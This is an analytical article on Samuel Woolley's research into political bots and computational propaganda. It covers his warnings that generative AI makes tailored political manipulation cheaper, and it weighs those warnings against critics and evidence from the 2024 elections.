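# Samuel Woolley's warnings about generative AI and political manipulation

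## Woolley's research on political bots before generative AI

Samuel Woolley is a communication scholar who studies how political groups use new media technology to manipulate public opinion. According to his *Academic Curriculum Vitae* (2024), he has held a chair in disinformation studies at the University of Pittsburgh since 2024, spent the previous five years at the University of Texas at Austin, and was earlier director of research at the University of Oxford's Computational Propaganda Research Project. His books are *Computational Propaganda* (2018, edited with Philip Howard), *The Reality Game* (2020), *Bots* (2022, with Nick Monaco) and *Manufacturing Consensus* (2023). Building on research on much cruder software, he has warned since about 2022 that generative AI (systems that produce new text, images, audio or video on request) makes tailored political manipulation cheaper and easier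 to scale.

That research began in the autumn of 2013 at the University of Washington, where Howard supervised Woolley's doctorate. Woolley (2020) recalls in *The evolution of computational propaganda* that it was prompted by groups such as the Syrian Electronic Army, which had used automated Twitter and Facebook profiles during the Arab Spring to inflate support for embattled regimes and suppress their opponents' messages. Woolley and Howard called this practice computational propaganda, meaning the use of automation and algorithms on social media to try to manipulate public opinion. Its basic tool is the bot. Broadly, a bot is any software that automates a task a person would otherwise have to do, and many bots are harmless, such as those that post a newspaper's headlines. In this research the word mostly means an automated social media account. A sock puppet, by contrast, is a fake account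 that a person runs by hand under an invented or borrowed identity.

### The Massachusetts Senate race of 2010

Woolley's favourite early example is the special election for Ted Kennedy's old Senate seat, in which the Democrat Martha Coakley faced the Republican Scott Brown. He told the story in two interviews in early 2023, *Samuel Woolley on Manufacturing Consensus* (Hendrix, 2023) and the Democracy Paradox podcast's *Samuel Woolley on Bots, Artificial Intelligence, and Digital Propaganda*. In his telling, activists in Iowa from the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, set up several hundred automated accounts to accuse Coakley of being anti-Catholic, a damaging charge in Massachusetts. Hundreds of people suddenly seemed to be making the same complaint. Ordinary users and influencers began to repeat it, then newspapers wrote about it, and by then it could spread without the bots.

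Woolley calls this process manufacturing consensus, which means creating the illusion that an idea has wide support so that people, algorithms and journalists take it up. He adapted the phrase from *Manufacturing Consent*, Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky's book on how elites steer the mass media. He changed "consent" to "consensus" to make the point that social media can simulate agreement that something matters, which he thinks is more powerful than willingness to discuss it. He uses the term information laundering for the last step, in which a reporter or politician repeats the planted message in good faith. Bot makers told him that this was their main goal, because they valued one mention by a well-placed person more than persuading a great many people directly.

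Many bots are designed to influence which topics platforms promote, so they never try to argue with anyone. People often tell Woolley that no random account could fool them, and he replies that such accounts "are not built to talk to you". Platforms rank and recommend topics partly by traffic, so a few hundred accounts posting the same hashtag can make a platform show the topic to real users as a trend. Woolley later gave the example of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. Bots and sock puppets converged on a hashtag alleging that the surviving student David Hogg and his classmates were actors. By Woolley's account, it topped YouTube's trending list the same day, and several news outlets that were watching the trends picked up the story.

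Woolley mentions that Coakley lost but offers no evidence that the bots caused her defeat. He relies on a study by the researchers Panagiotis Metaxas and Eni Mustafaraj for the facts of the case. The case shows how a handful of operators can get a smear into the press, but it doesn't show how many voters the smear swayed.

### The 2017 study of the US presidential election

In *Computational Propaganda in the United States of America*, Woolley and Guilbeault (2017) examined whether bots could influence the flow of political information on social media during the presidential race between Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. This is a narrower question than whether bots could swing an election.

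The first half of the study draws on nine months of fieldwork in 2016, which included volunteering, visiting rallies and strategy workshops, and interviewing bot makers, consultants, campaign staff and party officials. "Jane", who worked for the Republican National Committee, called bots "a common tactic" at every level of campaigning but thought them a waste of money, because "likes and retweets don't equal votes". Several digital contractors shared her scepticism. The fieldwork also covered a list of nearly 500 apparently automated accounts that the Republican strategist Patrick Ruffini had compiled in April 2016. Within a month the accounts had sent about 400,000 messages about Trump and urged people to report Ted Cruz, Trump's rival for the nomination, to the Federal Communications Commission over his campaign's automated phone calls.

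For the second half, Woolley and Guilbeault collected about 17 million tweets from 1.8 million users between 1 and 11 November 2016. They ran the accounts through BotOrNot, a machine-learning tool that scores an account from 0 to 1 based on its profile, timing of posts, language and contacts. They counted any account scoring above 0.5 as a bot. Many accounts had vanished or were private, so the tool could score only 157,504 of the 1.8 million, under 9 percent. Of those it scored, 15,805 counted as bots, about one in ten.

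They then mapped who retweeted whom. The largest network of users who had retweeted each other contained 38,306 accounts, of which 3,517 were probable bots. To find its centre they used k-core decomposition, which removes the least-connected accounts layer by layer to leave a densely linked core. Nearly a third of the bots remained in layers where every account had at least ten connections. They also measured betweenness centrality, which is how often an account lies on the shortest path between two others, and which indicates how much it could control what passes between them. On this measure 204 bots scored above the average for all users.

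The authors counted 15,904 human users who had retweeted bots, and 695 bots that they had retweeted. These figures need caution because they imply about 23 human retweeters per bot, while the paper gives an average of two. The largest cluster of bots around pro-Trump hashtags had 944 members, compared with 264 for the largest around pro-Clinton hashtags. Unlike the Clinton cluster, the Trump cluster was also more tightly knit than random networks of the same size, a possible sign of coordination.

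From this Woolley and Guilbeault concluded that bots had "reached positions of measurable influence". The wording is defensible if "positions" means only places in a network. An account at the centre of a network can spread a message widely, but its place there does not show whether the message changed any reader's mind. They left that question to future studies. Even so, they closed by raising the possibility that bots were "a key player" in helping social media tilt the election towards Trump, which their data do little to support.

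### Simple software with people behind it

The political bots Woolley described were simpler than readers may picture after ChatGPT. In *We're fighting fake news AI bots by using more AI* (2020), an article for MIT Technology Review, he noted that many people assumed machine learning let these bots study their surroundings and converse in sophisticated ways. The typical bot of the period worked from something like a spreadsheet, picking one of a fixed set of messages and posting it on a timer, whereas a bot built on a language model can compose new messages. In *Bots and Computational Propaganda*, a literature review from the same year, Woolley wrote that even the most advanced social bots struggled with emotion, humour and sarcasm, which made them easier to spot than accounts that mixed automation with human work.

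Woolley's maxim was that "there's always a person behind a bot." Someone decides which candidate the software will praise and whom it will attack, so the builder's intentions and prejudices carry over into the output. Often a person also posts directly from the account. Bot makers told Woolley that logging on once a month to post something by hand was enough to get an automated account past the platforms' detection systems. Because people were behind the bots, he preferred interviews and fieldwork to counting posts. He also argued that simple tools had led to the democratisation of propaganda, since anyone with a little code, or a service that required none, could now run a small campaign of the sort that once took a government or a large company.

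Woolley's *The Reality Game* looked at what might come next. The publisher's description lists humanlike automated voices, machine learning, "deepfake" video and images, interactive memes and virtual reality, with more emphasis on sound and pictures than on text. The Economist's *Open Future* series, which printed an extract, reported his worry that computational propaganda would be even worse in the 2020 election than in 2016. The book's argument was less definite about timing than its subtitle, *How the Next Wave of Technology Will Break the Truth*, might suggest. In March 2023 Woolley was still telling Democracy Paradox that most existing AI bots were "not particularly intelligent".

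### Were the bots really bots?

The first criticism concerns detection. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer (formerly BotOrNot) on 4,134 accounts already labelled as human or automated, including American and German legislators and self-declared bots. They weighted the sample to match their assumption that 15 percent of Twitter accounts were bots, and applied a strict cut-off of 0.76 from an earlier study. Of the accounts Botometer flagged as bots, 41 percent belonged to people, and it missed about 80 percent of the real bots.

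Among 100,000 accounts, 15,000 would be bots, and the tool would catch about 3,000 of them. It would also wrongly flag roughly 2,100 of the 85,000 humans. That error rate is only about 2.5 percent, but humans so outnumber bots that they would still make up a large share of the flagged accounts.

These figures do not transfer directly to the 2017 study, which used an older version of the tool and a lower cut-off. With any given version, a lower cut-off catches more bots but also mislabels more people as bots. But the tool was much better at telling American politicians from bots than it was with German politicians, and the 2017 tweets were in English. Woolley and Guilbeault had warned that BotOrNot often mistook organisations' accounts, such as @BarackObama, for bots. One of the most retweeted "bots" in their results was @TeamTrump, which looks very much like that kind of mistake. Their estimate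 of one in ten is therefore uncertain, and so is the finding about the core of the network, which depends on the same labels.

Gallwitz (2021) went further, arguing in *The Rise and Fall of "Social Bot" Research* that the alleged bots in such studies are "almost exclusively normal people". This is a serious objection to lists that a classifier produced with no manual check, but it does not refute the interviews in which party staff and bot makers described using the tools themselves. Woolley told Hendrix that there was "a lot of bragging" among these interviewees, so their accounts are better evidence that campaigns used bots than that the bots worked.

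### Did any of it change minds?

The second criticism would hold even if researchers could detect bots perfectly. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, published by Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues in January 2023, was the most careful test so far of the best-known operation of 2016. The Internet Research Agency, an organisation with close links to the Russian government, had run accounts that posed as Americans. The researchers matched the survey answers of 1,496 Americans, collected in April and October 2016 and again after the vote, to the posts that had appeared in their Twitter feeds.

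Exposure was very uneven. One percent of respondents accounted for 70 percent of it, and strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump, saw about nine times as many of the Russian posts as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed held about 4 of these posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in respondents' positions on issues, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their vote. They estimated the shift in the vote for Trump at minus 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from minus 1.15 to plus 0.78.

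Eady and colleagues acknowledge that the study covers one platform, could not randomise who saw what, and measures posts that reached users' feeds, whether or not they read them. It also concerns Russian influence accounts, a category that only partly overlaps with bots. Even so, if the people most exposed to an operation of that size showed no detectable change in their votes or opinions, a few hundred accounts repeating a hashtag are unlikely to have done more by the same means.

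### Woolley's reply

In 2017 Woolley and Guilbeault called it a straw man to dismiss digital tactics merely because nobody could show a direct link between social media and votes. In his 2020 review Woolley conceded that research showing large offline effects "remains slim". He also told PBS that the concern had been about changes in public opinion, not necessarily in votes.

Woolley replied most fully in the interview with Hendrix, published the same month as the Eady study. Asked whether computational propaganda works, he said that questions about votes and election results are "the wrong questions", and that anonymity and automation make them unanswerable on social media. He proposed looking at particular groups instead. In countries such as Turkey, Libya and Myanmar, he said, people in power had used bots and sock puppets to attack journalists and activists until some of them left the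 platforms, suffered mental illness or were physically harmed. He said communities of colour and diaspora communities were also frequent targets. Drawing on the work of Kate Starbird, who studies online rumours, he urged researchers to study second-order effects, meaning consequences other than changed votes or beliefs, such as a rigged online poll or a gain for an extremist group.

"Unanswerable" is too strong, because Eady and colleagues partly answered the question for one campaign on one platform, with a margin of error. They could do so because Twitter had published a list of the accounts involved. Woolley's point holds where no such list exists. The fallback claim about public opinion is also open to doubt, since Eady and colleagues measured attitudes in the same study and found no change.

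The reply changes the claim instead of defending the suggestion that bots helped Trump in 2016. Evidence that trolls drove a Turkish reporter off Twitter has no bearing on how people in Wisconsin voted. But it would be unfair to call the reply a retreat invented for the occasion, because the 2017 study was already designed to measure the flow of information rather than votes, and the Massachusetts story was always about getting a smear into the newspapers. Harassment can also do damage without persuading anyone, and a journalist who has closed an account can report that damage whether the attackers were software or people.

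The narrower claim lacks any measure of the size of the impact. Woolley promised that anyone who looks at specific subgroups will "find an impact right away". That is probably true, but partly because researchers would be looking where they already know the attacks took place. Such cases show that the harm exists, but not how common it is or how much automation adds to what hired humans could do anyway.

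Eady and colleagues are an unexpected source of support for Woolley on second-order effects. They concede that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded, which increased distrust of elections. They use "second-order effects" more narrowly than Woolley does, to mean the domestic reaction that an operation provokes. Their point is awkward for everyone who warns about manipulation, because if belief in the power of bots does some of the damage, overstating that power adds to it.

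## The warning about generative AI and the 2024 interviews with campaign consultants

In the extract from *The Reality Game* that The Economist printed, Woolley forecast that deceptive campaigns would grow more powerful, much as email scams had progressed from the "Nigerian prince" letter to sophisticated phishing. Generative AI software became available over the next four years, and his warnings became more specific as he talked to the people using it.

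### The warning by date

In February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Woolley published a commentary with Martin Riedl and Inga Trauthig for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Woolley lists it in his curriculum vitae as *Computational propaganda is here to stay*. The same year, in *Digital Propaganda*, an essay for the Journal of Democracy, he described a shift from crude bot networks to "semi-organic" campaigns, which combine coordinated human users with AI software. He based this on more than 70 interviews with people who produce or track such campaigns. AI was one of the trends in the essay, alongside political influencers and encrypted messaging apps.

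ChatGPT did not immediately make Woolley more alarmed. In March 2023 he told Democracy Paradox that an artificially intelligent bot, unlike a spreadsheet-based one, can learn from what people write to it and choose what to do within limits its makers set. But he added that even ChatGPT was very expensive to run and had "detectable tells", and that people were already building software to catch it. He expected such bots to become harder to track as the technology improved. Within a year, a single candidate for office could afford an AI caller.

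His language was firmer by the summer of 2024. In *Self-Regulation Won’t Prevent Problematic Political Uses of Generative AI*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Woolley and Trauthig (2024) wrote that campaigners were already using AI. Their strongest claim was that AI was "now playing a central role" in operations that target vulnerable groups with disinformation and harassment to upend elections. They credited this to "recent work", not to their own interviews. They also wrote that American campaigns were still at an early stage with the technology, and that widespread manipulative use would "likely emerge in future cycles".

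The article's most dramatic forecast comes from an interviewee, Craig, who called 2024 the "beta version" and said, "The really extremely bad stuff is coming in 2026." Woolley and Trauthig describe him in one place as a Democratic consultant and in another as co-founder of a political AI company, so he had a commercial interest in people believing that the technology is powerful.

In September 2024 Woolley spoke to the Austin television station KXAN about deepfakes, which are AI-made images, audio or video of events that never happened. According to the Strauss Center's *Deepfakes* (2024), he argued that a deepfake repeats an idea that somebody wants voters to remember, and that "it doesn't matter if you believe something to be true" for repetition to fix it in memory. This is closer to his older argument about manufacturing consensus than to the warning about tailored messages, because repetition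 puts the same idea in front of everyone, while tailoring gives each group something different. A campaign can do both, but evidence for one doesn't support claims about the other.

In October, Woolley (2024) returned to tailoring in *To Overcome AI-Enabled Propaganda, Support Communities Already Fighting It*, a commentary for CIGI. He reported as a key finding that generative AI's "greatest impact is in cultural and linguistic mimicry", meaning that it helps a sender "look like a tribe member" in order to change people's minds. He also wrote that, according to the consultants and vendors his team had interviewed, political operators increasingly used AI and automation to enlarge and sharpen disinformation campaigns. Both of his 2024 articles discuss scale and precision but give no prices. The only firm cost figure comes from a candidate his colleagues interviewed.

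### Who the researchers interviewed

Woolley's Propaganda Research Lab, then at the University of Texas at Austin, conducted the interviews between January and April 2024. *Political Machines* (Martin, Jackson and colleagues, 2024), with Woolley as fourth author, presented the results that June. Woolley puts the number of interviewees at 20, but the list in *How Are Political Campaigners in the US Using Generative AI?* (Hendrix, 2024) adds up to 21, perhaps because one person fitted two descriptions. It consists of eight Democratic and four Republican consultants, three vendors of political AI tools, a candidate, a digital organiser, and experts on law, technology, extremism and online safety.

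The team sought people who knew the field, so this was not a random sample of campaigns. The interviews can show what some well-placed people were doing and worrying about in early 2024, but not what share of campaigns did the same.

The interviewees mostly described mundane uses of generative AI. Woolley and Trauthig reported that the most common was data analysis behind the scenes. Several interviewees praised generative AI for fundraising. Some were excited about AI avatars that could speak for an absent candidate, while others called the idea misleading. Those working on federal races were reluctant to use AI to communicate with voters at all, because reporters and researchers were watching national campaigns closely. They were waiting to see what worked in state and local contests, which attract less scrutiny.

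Most of the consultants said they followed unwritten rules against using false content, misleading people about how to vote, and hiding from voters that they were dealing with AI. They said they could and would bend these rules when necessary. None admitted to manipulation, though most suspected their opponents of it. Many felt compelled to use the technology because they feared falling behind.

Woolley's co-authors reached a different main conclusion from the same interviews. In *Forget Deepfakes*, Jackson and Martin (2024) argued that commentators had paid too much attention to the content generative AI can produce for the public. They suggested that its greatest impact might come from its ability to collect and summarise what voters tell a campaign. Woolley's October article put mimicry first, which involves producing content. The two abilities can work together, since a campaign that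 knows what a group has said can imitate it better. But the disagreement over which matters most suggests that the "key finding" drawn from these 20 interviews depends heavily on interpretation.

### How tailored manipulation would work

Together, Woolley's articles and the interviews describe a process in which campaigns use voter data to choose an audience, then create a message, deliver it and receive the voter's reply. Generative AI does not make every step cheaper.

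Campaigns often hold more data than their staff have time to read. A large language model, the kind of generative AI that produces text and can hold a conversation, can do the first reading. Some interviewees told Jackson and Martin that it was already common to upload spreadsheets to tools such as the paid version of ChatGPT and ask questions about them. This saves time for analysts, and it helps small campaigns without analysts the most. It is the best-documented part of the process because many interviewees described doing it.

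The campaign then decides whom to approach. Microtargeting, which means sending different political messages to small groups or individuals based on data about them, long predates generative AI. Woolley and Trauthig's interviewees found the new tools especially useful for reaching people about local issues. But a model that sorts a list quickly does not correct its errors, so a fluent message can still be wasted on the wrong household. Jackson and Martin note that canvassing lists in state and city races are frequently wrong, and two Democratic consultants, Mike Nellis and Roy Moskowitz, told them that many existing targeting tools were poor and prone to error.

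Generative AI saves the most work in writing. For a scripted bot, a person has to write every line in the spreadsheet, so ten versions of a message take roughly ten times the work. A language model can produce the tenth version with almost no extra work, even in another language. Woolley says that campaigns can combine this with large-scale analysis of voter data to add cultural and geographical detail. Craig's company had a motto for this approach, "look like, act like, talk like". The same ability has ordinary uses, such as translation. *Using AI for Multilingual Voter Outreach and Translation*, from the campaign technology investor Higher Ground Labs, recommends AI to progressive groups because translating campaign material by hand takes so much time and money.

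Generative AI has less effect on how messages are delivered. A message still needs an advertisement, a phone number or an account that the platform will tolerate, and a language model does not supply any of these. Woolley told Democracy Paradox about a market in old social media accounts, which buyers automate. Platforms are less likely to delete these accounts because they have a long history of human use. In 2024 he and Trauthig added that X, formerly Twitter, let automated accounts carry its blue check mark without disclosing that they were automated. These are weaknesses in how platforms check identity, and lax checks also helped the simple bots of 2016.

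The new software differs most clearly from the old in its ability to answer a voter's reply. A spreadsheet bot cannot answer a question its author did not foresee, so a campaign that wanted a conversation needed a volunteer or a paid caller. Shamaine Daniels, the candidate in the study, used an AI caller named Ashley instead. Its maker, Ilya Mouzykantskii, gave it a robotic voice and had it disclose that it was artificial. He told the researchers that AI voices would soon sound exactly like people, and that some future callers would probably not have robotic voices.

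Ashley's calls also produced new data, since software could record and transcribe each conversation, then condense many transcripts into a short list of points for the campaign. The longest conversation lasted about three minutes. Daniels told Jackson and Martin that a two-question poll had cost $15,000 in 2023, and that Ashley cost much less and also asked open-ended questions. The price comparison is useful but imperfect, because a pollster tries to reach a representative sample, while an AI caller collects answers only from people willing to talk to it.

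In 2024 the evidence for this last part of the process therefore came from one candidate's experience with one product. The market has grown since. Deseret News (2026) reported that by May 2026 a company called Convos was sending mass text messages for campaigns and using a chatbot to answer anyone who replied. The company trains each chatbot on the candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points. This is conversational persuasion, an attempt to change someone's view through dialogue instead of a fixed message. The 2024 interviews included no experiments, so they can't show whether dialogue persuades better than a fixed message.

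### How far to trust the interviews

Woolley acknowledged the main difficulty, which is that genuine uses of AI are hard to tell from "wishful marketing", especially in politics. He also wrote that campaigns often obscure the truth deliberately. He interviewed vendors and consultants to get past the hype, but they also help produce it.

Interviewees who sell AI tools gain by overstating what the tools can do for clients and by keeping quiet about anything deceptive the tools do to voters. The interviews may therefore exaggerate the power of AI and understate its misuse. Nellis, who co-founded the AI writing company Quiller, told Digiday that AI was revolutionising campaigns "in the most boring way", chiefly by getting emails and press releases out faster. That is believable, though his company sells faster drafting.

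Surveys offer a partial check. The AAPC Foundation (2025), which is affiliated with the American Association of Political Consultants, surveyed 200 consultants in April and May 2025 and interviewed 15 in depth. The most common answer to how AI had helped them most was drafting proposals, presentations and internal documents, named by 32 percent. Few used it to target voters or produce finished material. Asked about AI's greatest future opportunities, 39 percent chose summarising and analysing large amounts of text.

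These answers fit the mundane picture in the Lawfare article better than the CIGI article's account of tailored messages for pivotal groups. Woolley had written that, according to many interviewees, AI was "quickly becoming a core tool" for analysing voters. A year later that was not yet true of most consultants, which suggests that the researchers had talked to people who adopted AI earlier than most of their profession. The survey also has a weakness, because consultants are no more likely to admit manipulation to a trade body than to academics.

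Adoption then rose quickly. In its March 2026 follow-up, AAPC (2026) found that nearly six in ten consultants used AI every day and more than eight in ten used it every week. A gap had opened between those who used it as a chatbot and heavier users, more often at large firms, who had moved on to enterprise tools and AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little human direction. The 2024 interviewees were right that AI use would grow, but frequent use is not evidence of tailored manipulation.

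A larger gap is that the researchers interviewed the people who send messages, not those who receive them. To "look like a tribe member" and thereby change minds, a sender has to pass as a member of the group and then persuade, and only the recipients can show whether either happened. Jackson and Martin acknowledged the problem and called for studies of how voters respond, to replace "folk theories".

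One of their interviewees, the Democratic consultant Taryn Rosenkranz, also gave a reason to doubt that being cheap makes a technique powerful: any form of political communication risks turning into spam once everyone uses it. If one campaign can send a million personalised texts for very little, so can its rivals, and voters may stop reading any of them. This objection is strongest against messages people recognise as campaign material. A message that voters believe came from a neighbour might keep working for longer. Much of Woolley's case therefore depends on mimicry, which nobody in the study tested.

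### Why minority and diaspora communities

Woolley expects the harm to fall most heavily on minority and diaspora communities, a view he held before generative AI became widely available. He co-wrote reports on electoral propaganda in communities of colour in 2021 and 2022, testified on the subject to a House subcommittee in 2022, and helped survey Cuban, Indian and Mexican Americans about political talk on WhatsApp.

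Woolley argues that political operators spread disinformation by exploiting the shortage of reliable material about American politics and elections in languages other than English. A false claim in Spanish or Tagalog meets fewer corrections than the same claim in English. Communities that speak these languages are also under-represented in mainstream politics, and propagandists can play on their specific fears, for instance about immigration. Trauthig notes that diaspora communities use WhatsApp and Telegram to stay in touch, and that outsiders cannot easily see what circulates in private chats there.

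Language used to give small communities some protection from propaganda, and generative AI could weaken it. A propagandist who wanted to deceive such a community had to find someone who spoke its language and knew its references, which was often not worth the expense for a few thousand voters. If software can supply the language and the references, small groups become affordable targets. This is the most persuasive part of Woolley's case because it identifies a particular cost that AI removes. An election office or a community group can also use the same software to fill the information gap with accurate material.

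His examples support the argument less well. He cites the false claim, made by leading Republicans in 2024, that Haitian Americans in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets, and the false claim that undocumented immigrants were voting illegally in large numbers. These stories about minorities circulated among the general public and were not written in a community's own idiom to win its trust. Politicians could also spread them without AI. The examples show that disinformation harms these communities, but not that AI-made mimicry is the cause.

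Woolley partly allows for this. The community leaders his team worked with see the problem as structural and centuries old, built into institutions and laws as well as technology, and he agrees that AI and social media are only part of it. He writes that many of these leaders live in constant fear that their friends and relatives will be the next targets. This fear is itself a harm, of the kind he had earlier urged researchers to study instead of election results.

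### The remedies of 2024

In July Woolley and Trauthig argued that the industry would not restrain itself. The consultants' unwritten rules carried no penalties. OpenAI barred the use of ChatGPT for political campaigning, yet Robert Kennedy's presidential campaign had built a chatbot on related technology from Microsoft. Journalists who used it got the answer that Kennedy believed vaccines cause autism.

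Woolley and Trauthig wanted the government to punish voter suppression, fraud, defamation and incitement committed with AI, rather than ban generative AI from politics. Joe, a Republican consultant, made the same point when he said to worry about the drunk driver, not driving. Focusing on acts that are already illegal also means regulators don't have to judge partisan speech, which the First Amendment protects. Woolley and Trauthig asked Congress to pass two bills, one requiring disclaimers on political communications substantially generated by AI and the other prohibiting materially deceptive AI-made political advertisements. They also wanted the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Election Commission, which were then disputing who had authority, to work together.

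A case from that January supports their emphasis on existing law. Before New Hampshire's Democratic primary, voters received automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice and were meant to keep them from voting. Prosecutors charged the consultant responsible under voter suppression laws, as Jackson and Martin point out, and needed no law about AI. But prosecution comes after the damage and depends on finding the sender, which is difficult because of the anonymity Woolley and Trauthig describe.

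Punishing illegal acts also does not stop much of the tailoring. A truthful text message that software writes in a voter's own dialect, using that voter's data, neither suppresses votes nor defames anyone. Woolley and Trauthig therefore wanted disclosure to cover data collection and analysis as well as the finished advertisement. Jackson and Martin proposed a federal privacy law that would bind campaigns. Such a law would apply before anyone writes a message, and legislators could have passed it long before ChatGPT.

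In October Woolley wrote that Brazilian, Chinese, Filipino, Venezuelan and other American groups had built their own fact-checking and information literacy projects, but had repeatedly told his team that they lacked money and support. He proposed that the government fund these groups and bring them together to compare and copy what works, and that technology companies contribute money too. He also urged Congress to pass the John R. Lewis Voting Rights Advancement Act in response to the Supreme Court's weakening of the Voting Rights Act.

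Woolley calls the community projects "particularly effective" against falsehoods across languages and cultures, but cites no measurements. This is plausible, since people are more likely to listen to a correction from someone who knows their community. But volunteers who check claims one at a time will struggle to keep up with software that can produce a new version for every recipient. A tailored text also arrives on one person's phone, so a fact-checker can answer it only if that person passes it on.

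## The 2024 elections, the sceptics and Woolley's revised view

Many of the year's elections were over by the time Woolley proposed these remedies in October 2024. Euronews (2024) estimated that 3.7 billion people in more than 70 countries were eligible to vote that year, so it was a broad test of how generative AI would affect campaigns.

### What forecasters expected and what researchers counted

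In January the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the world's most severe short-term risk, with AI amplifying both. The Washington Post warned in an April headline that deepfakes threatened to upend elections and that no one could stop them. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, collect other forecasts, including one of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". Woolley had been more careful about timing. He and Trauthig expected AI to be widely used for manipulation in future election cycles, although they also described it as having a "central role" in disinformation operations already under way.

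After the American vote, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, said the risks had not materialised in a significant way (Clegg, 2024, *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*). Meta did catch several covert attempts to spread deepfakes, but in low volumes, according to Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024). Meta has an interest in reporting good news about its own platforms, but the independent counts that Simon and Altay gathered are similar.

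| Where | What the count covered | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's platforms, major elections worldwide | Misinformation rated by fact-checkers | Under 1% |
| Logically Facts, a fact-checking organisation | 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Items checked by professional fact-checkers | 1.9% |
| United States | Election misinformation logged by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |

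Britain's Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* quotes the institute's description of the volumes in the American campaign as "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate". In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, submitted to a parliamentary committee in January 2025, the institute's Samuel Stockwell reported no conclusive evidence that such material had meaningfully affected any election result in 2024.

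Woolley's co-author Trauthig led a study that sounds much more alarming. *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), published by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), recorded 215 incidents and found at least one in 80 percent of the 50 countries that held competitive national elections. Reports portrayed 69 percent of the incidents as harmful. But the 215 incidents average just over four per country, which is compatible with AI making up 1 percent of the misinformation in circulation. IPIE acknowledged in its press release that the effect on particular elections remained difficult to measure.

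Some of the harm was unrelated to changing votes. Stockwell describes deepfake pornography of female British politicians, several of whom said it had distressed them, and warns that more of it could deter women from standing. He also describes a candidate whose profile picture looked as if AI had edited it. Rumours spread that the man did not exist, and he received online abuse. Woolley had asked researchers to study second-order effects like these, though suspicion of AI, not a deepfake, harmed the candidate.

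All these counts cover only material that went viral, reached a fact-checker or made the news. A text message that software wrote for one voter would not appear in any of them, and this gap matters for Woolley's warning. The counts are therefore strong evidence against a flood of deepfakes but weak evidence about tailored messages.

### The review of 78 deepfakes

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined how much difference AI had made to the fakes that did appear. For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reviewed every case in a database that the magazine WIRED compiled during the year's elections.

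Kapoor and Narayanan found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. These included parodies, chatbots that gave wrong answers to sincere questions, and candidates who used AI openly. One Californian who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed his remarks and had a clone of his voice read them to voters. For each of the other 39 cases, they estimated that hiring a photo editor, video editor or voice actor instead would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. Four of these 39 were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 cases of political deception.

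Forgers often don't need AI. Someone made the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi appear to predict his opponent's victory by cutting the word "not" out of a genuine video. Such "cheap fakes" appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content in the News Literacy Project's American collection.

The imitation of President Biden's voice in New Hampshire shows how small the saving from AI could be. The street magician who made it told reporters that it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the call played a fixed recording, so a human impersonator could have supplied it about as easily. Saving a few hundred dollars on the recording would matter little to anyone who can pay for a robocall campaign.

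But the costs in the review are for single fakes, while Woolley warned about many versions of a message. If an impersonator charged $200 per recording, 10,000 different recordings would cost $2 million. At the magician's price, they would cost $10,000. The review's evidence can't rule out that such a saving would matter, though the database contains little evidence that anyone had tried to produce fakes this way. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that the database may have missed cases. A similar list from the German Marshall Fund, which covers a longer period, has 133 cases.

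### The sceptics' arguments

Narayanan and Kapoor had expected this outcome. They wrote in *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* (2023) that generative AI gives bad actors "a cost reduction, not new capabilities". They argued that the bottleneck had always been distributing disinformation, which AI did not make easier. Simon and Altay explain that distribution is difficult because voters have limited time and already receive more messages during an election than they can take in. Using AI to write an advertisement for free doesn't lower the price of showing it to people.

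This argument directly challenges Woolley's claim about scale. It is a weaker objection to his older account of manufacturing consensus, which was always about distribution. But a language model adds little to that tactic, because making a hashtag trend takes repetition more than good prose. A sceptic can accept Woolley's story about Massachusetts in 2010 and still doubt that generative AI makes the tactic more dangerous.

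Woolley and the sceptics are closer on cost than they seem, since his main point is also that AI makes manipulation cheaper. They differ over whether a large enough fall in price amounts to a new capability, as it arguably does for a city council candidate who could never afford a translator.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) disputes that cost and distribution were the main limits on deepfakes. It reports that influencers and political consultants kept their use of AI obvious or promotional because they feared legal consequences and damage to their reputations, and that social context determined whether content caught on. If that is right, some of the restraint in 2024 came from people with reputations to protect. Anonymous operators have less to fear, and 46 percent of the incidents IPIE studied had no known source.

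The sceptics also argue that demand for misinformation matters more than supply, because people look for information that fits their views. Kapoor and Narayanan think that successful misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it, so a crude fake is good enough, and a more sophisticated one will rarely convert opponents. Stockwell's evidence fits this, since the people who consumed deepfakes in 2024 often already agreed with their political message. Simon and Altay add that trust depends on the source. A poor phone video shared by the BBC will have far more impact than a polished one from an ordinary user, and AI can do little to make a source more trustworthy.

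Woolley's claim about mimicry contradicts that last point, because a message that makes a stranger "look like a tribe member" is an attempt to imitate a trusted source. An expert interviewed for *Apocalypse later?* (Jackson and Conroy, 2024) set the standard for such a message: "Unless AI can pretend to be your brother, the call doesn't matter." The evidence from 2024 doesn't settle the dispute, because researchers counted fakes and did not test whether voters believed the senders belonged to their own group.

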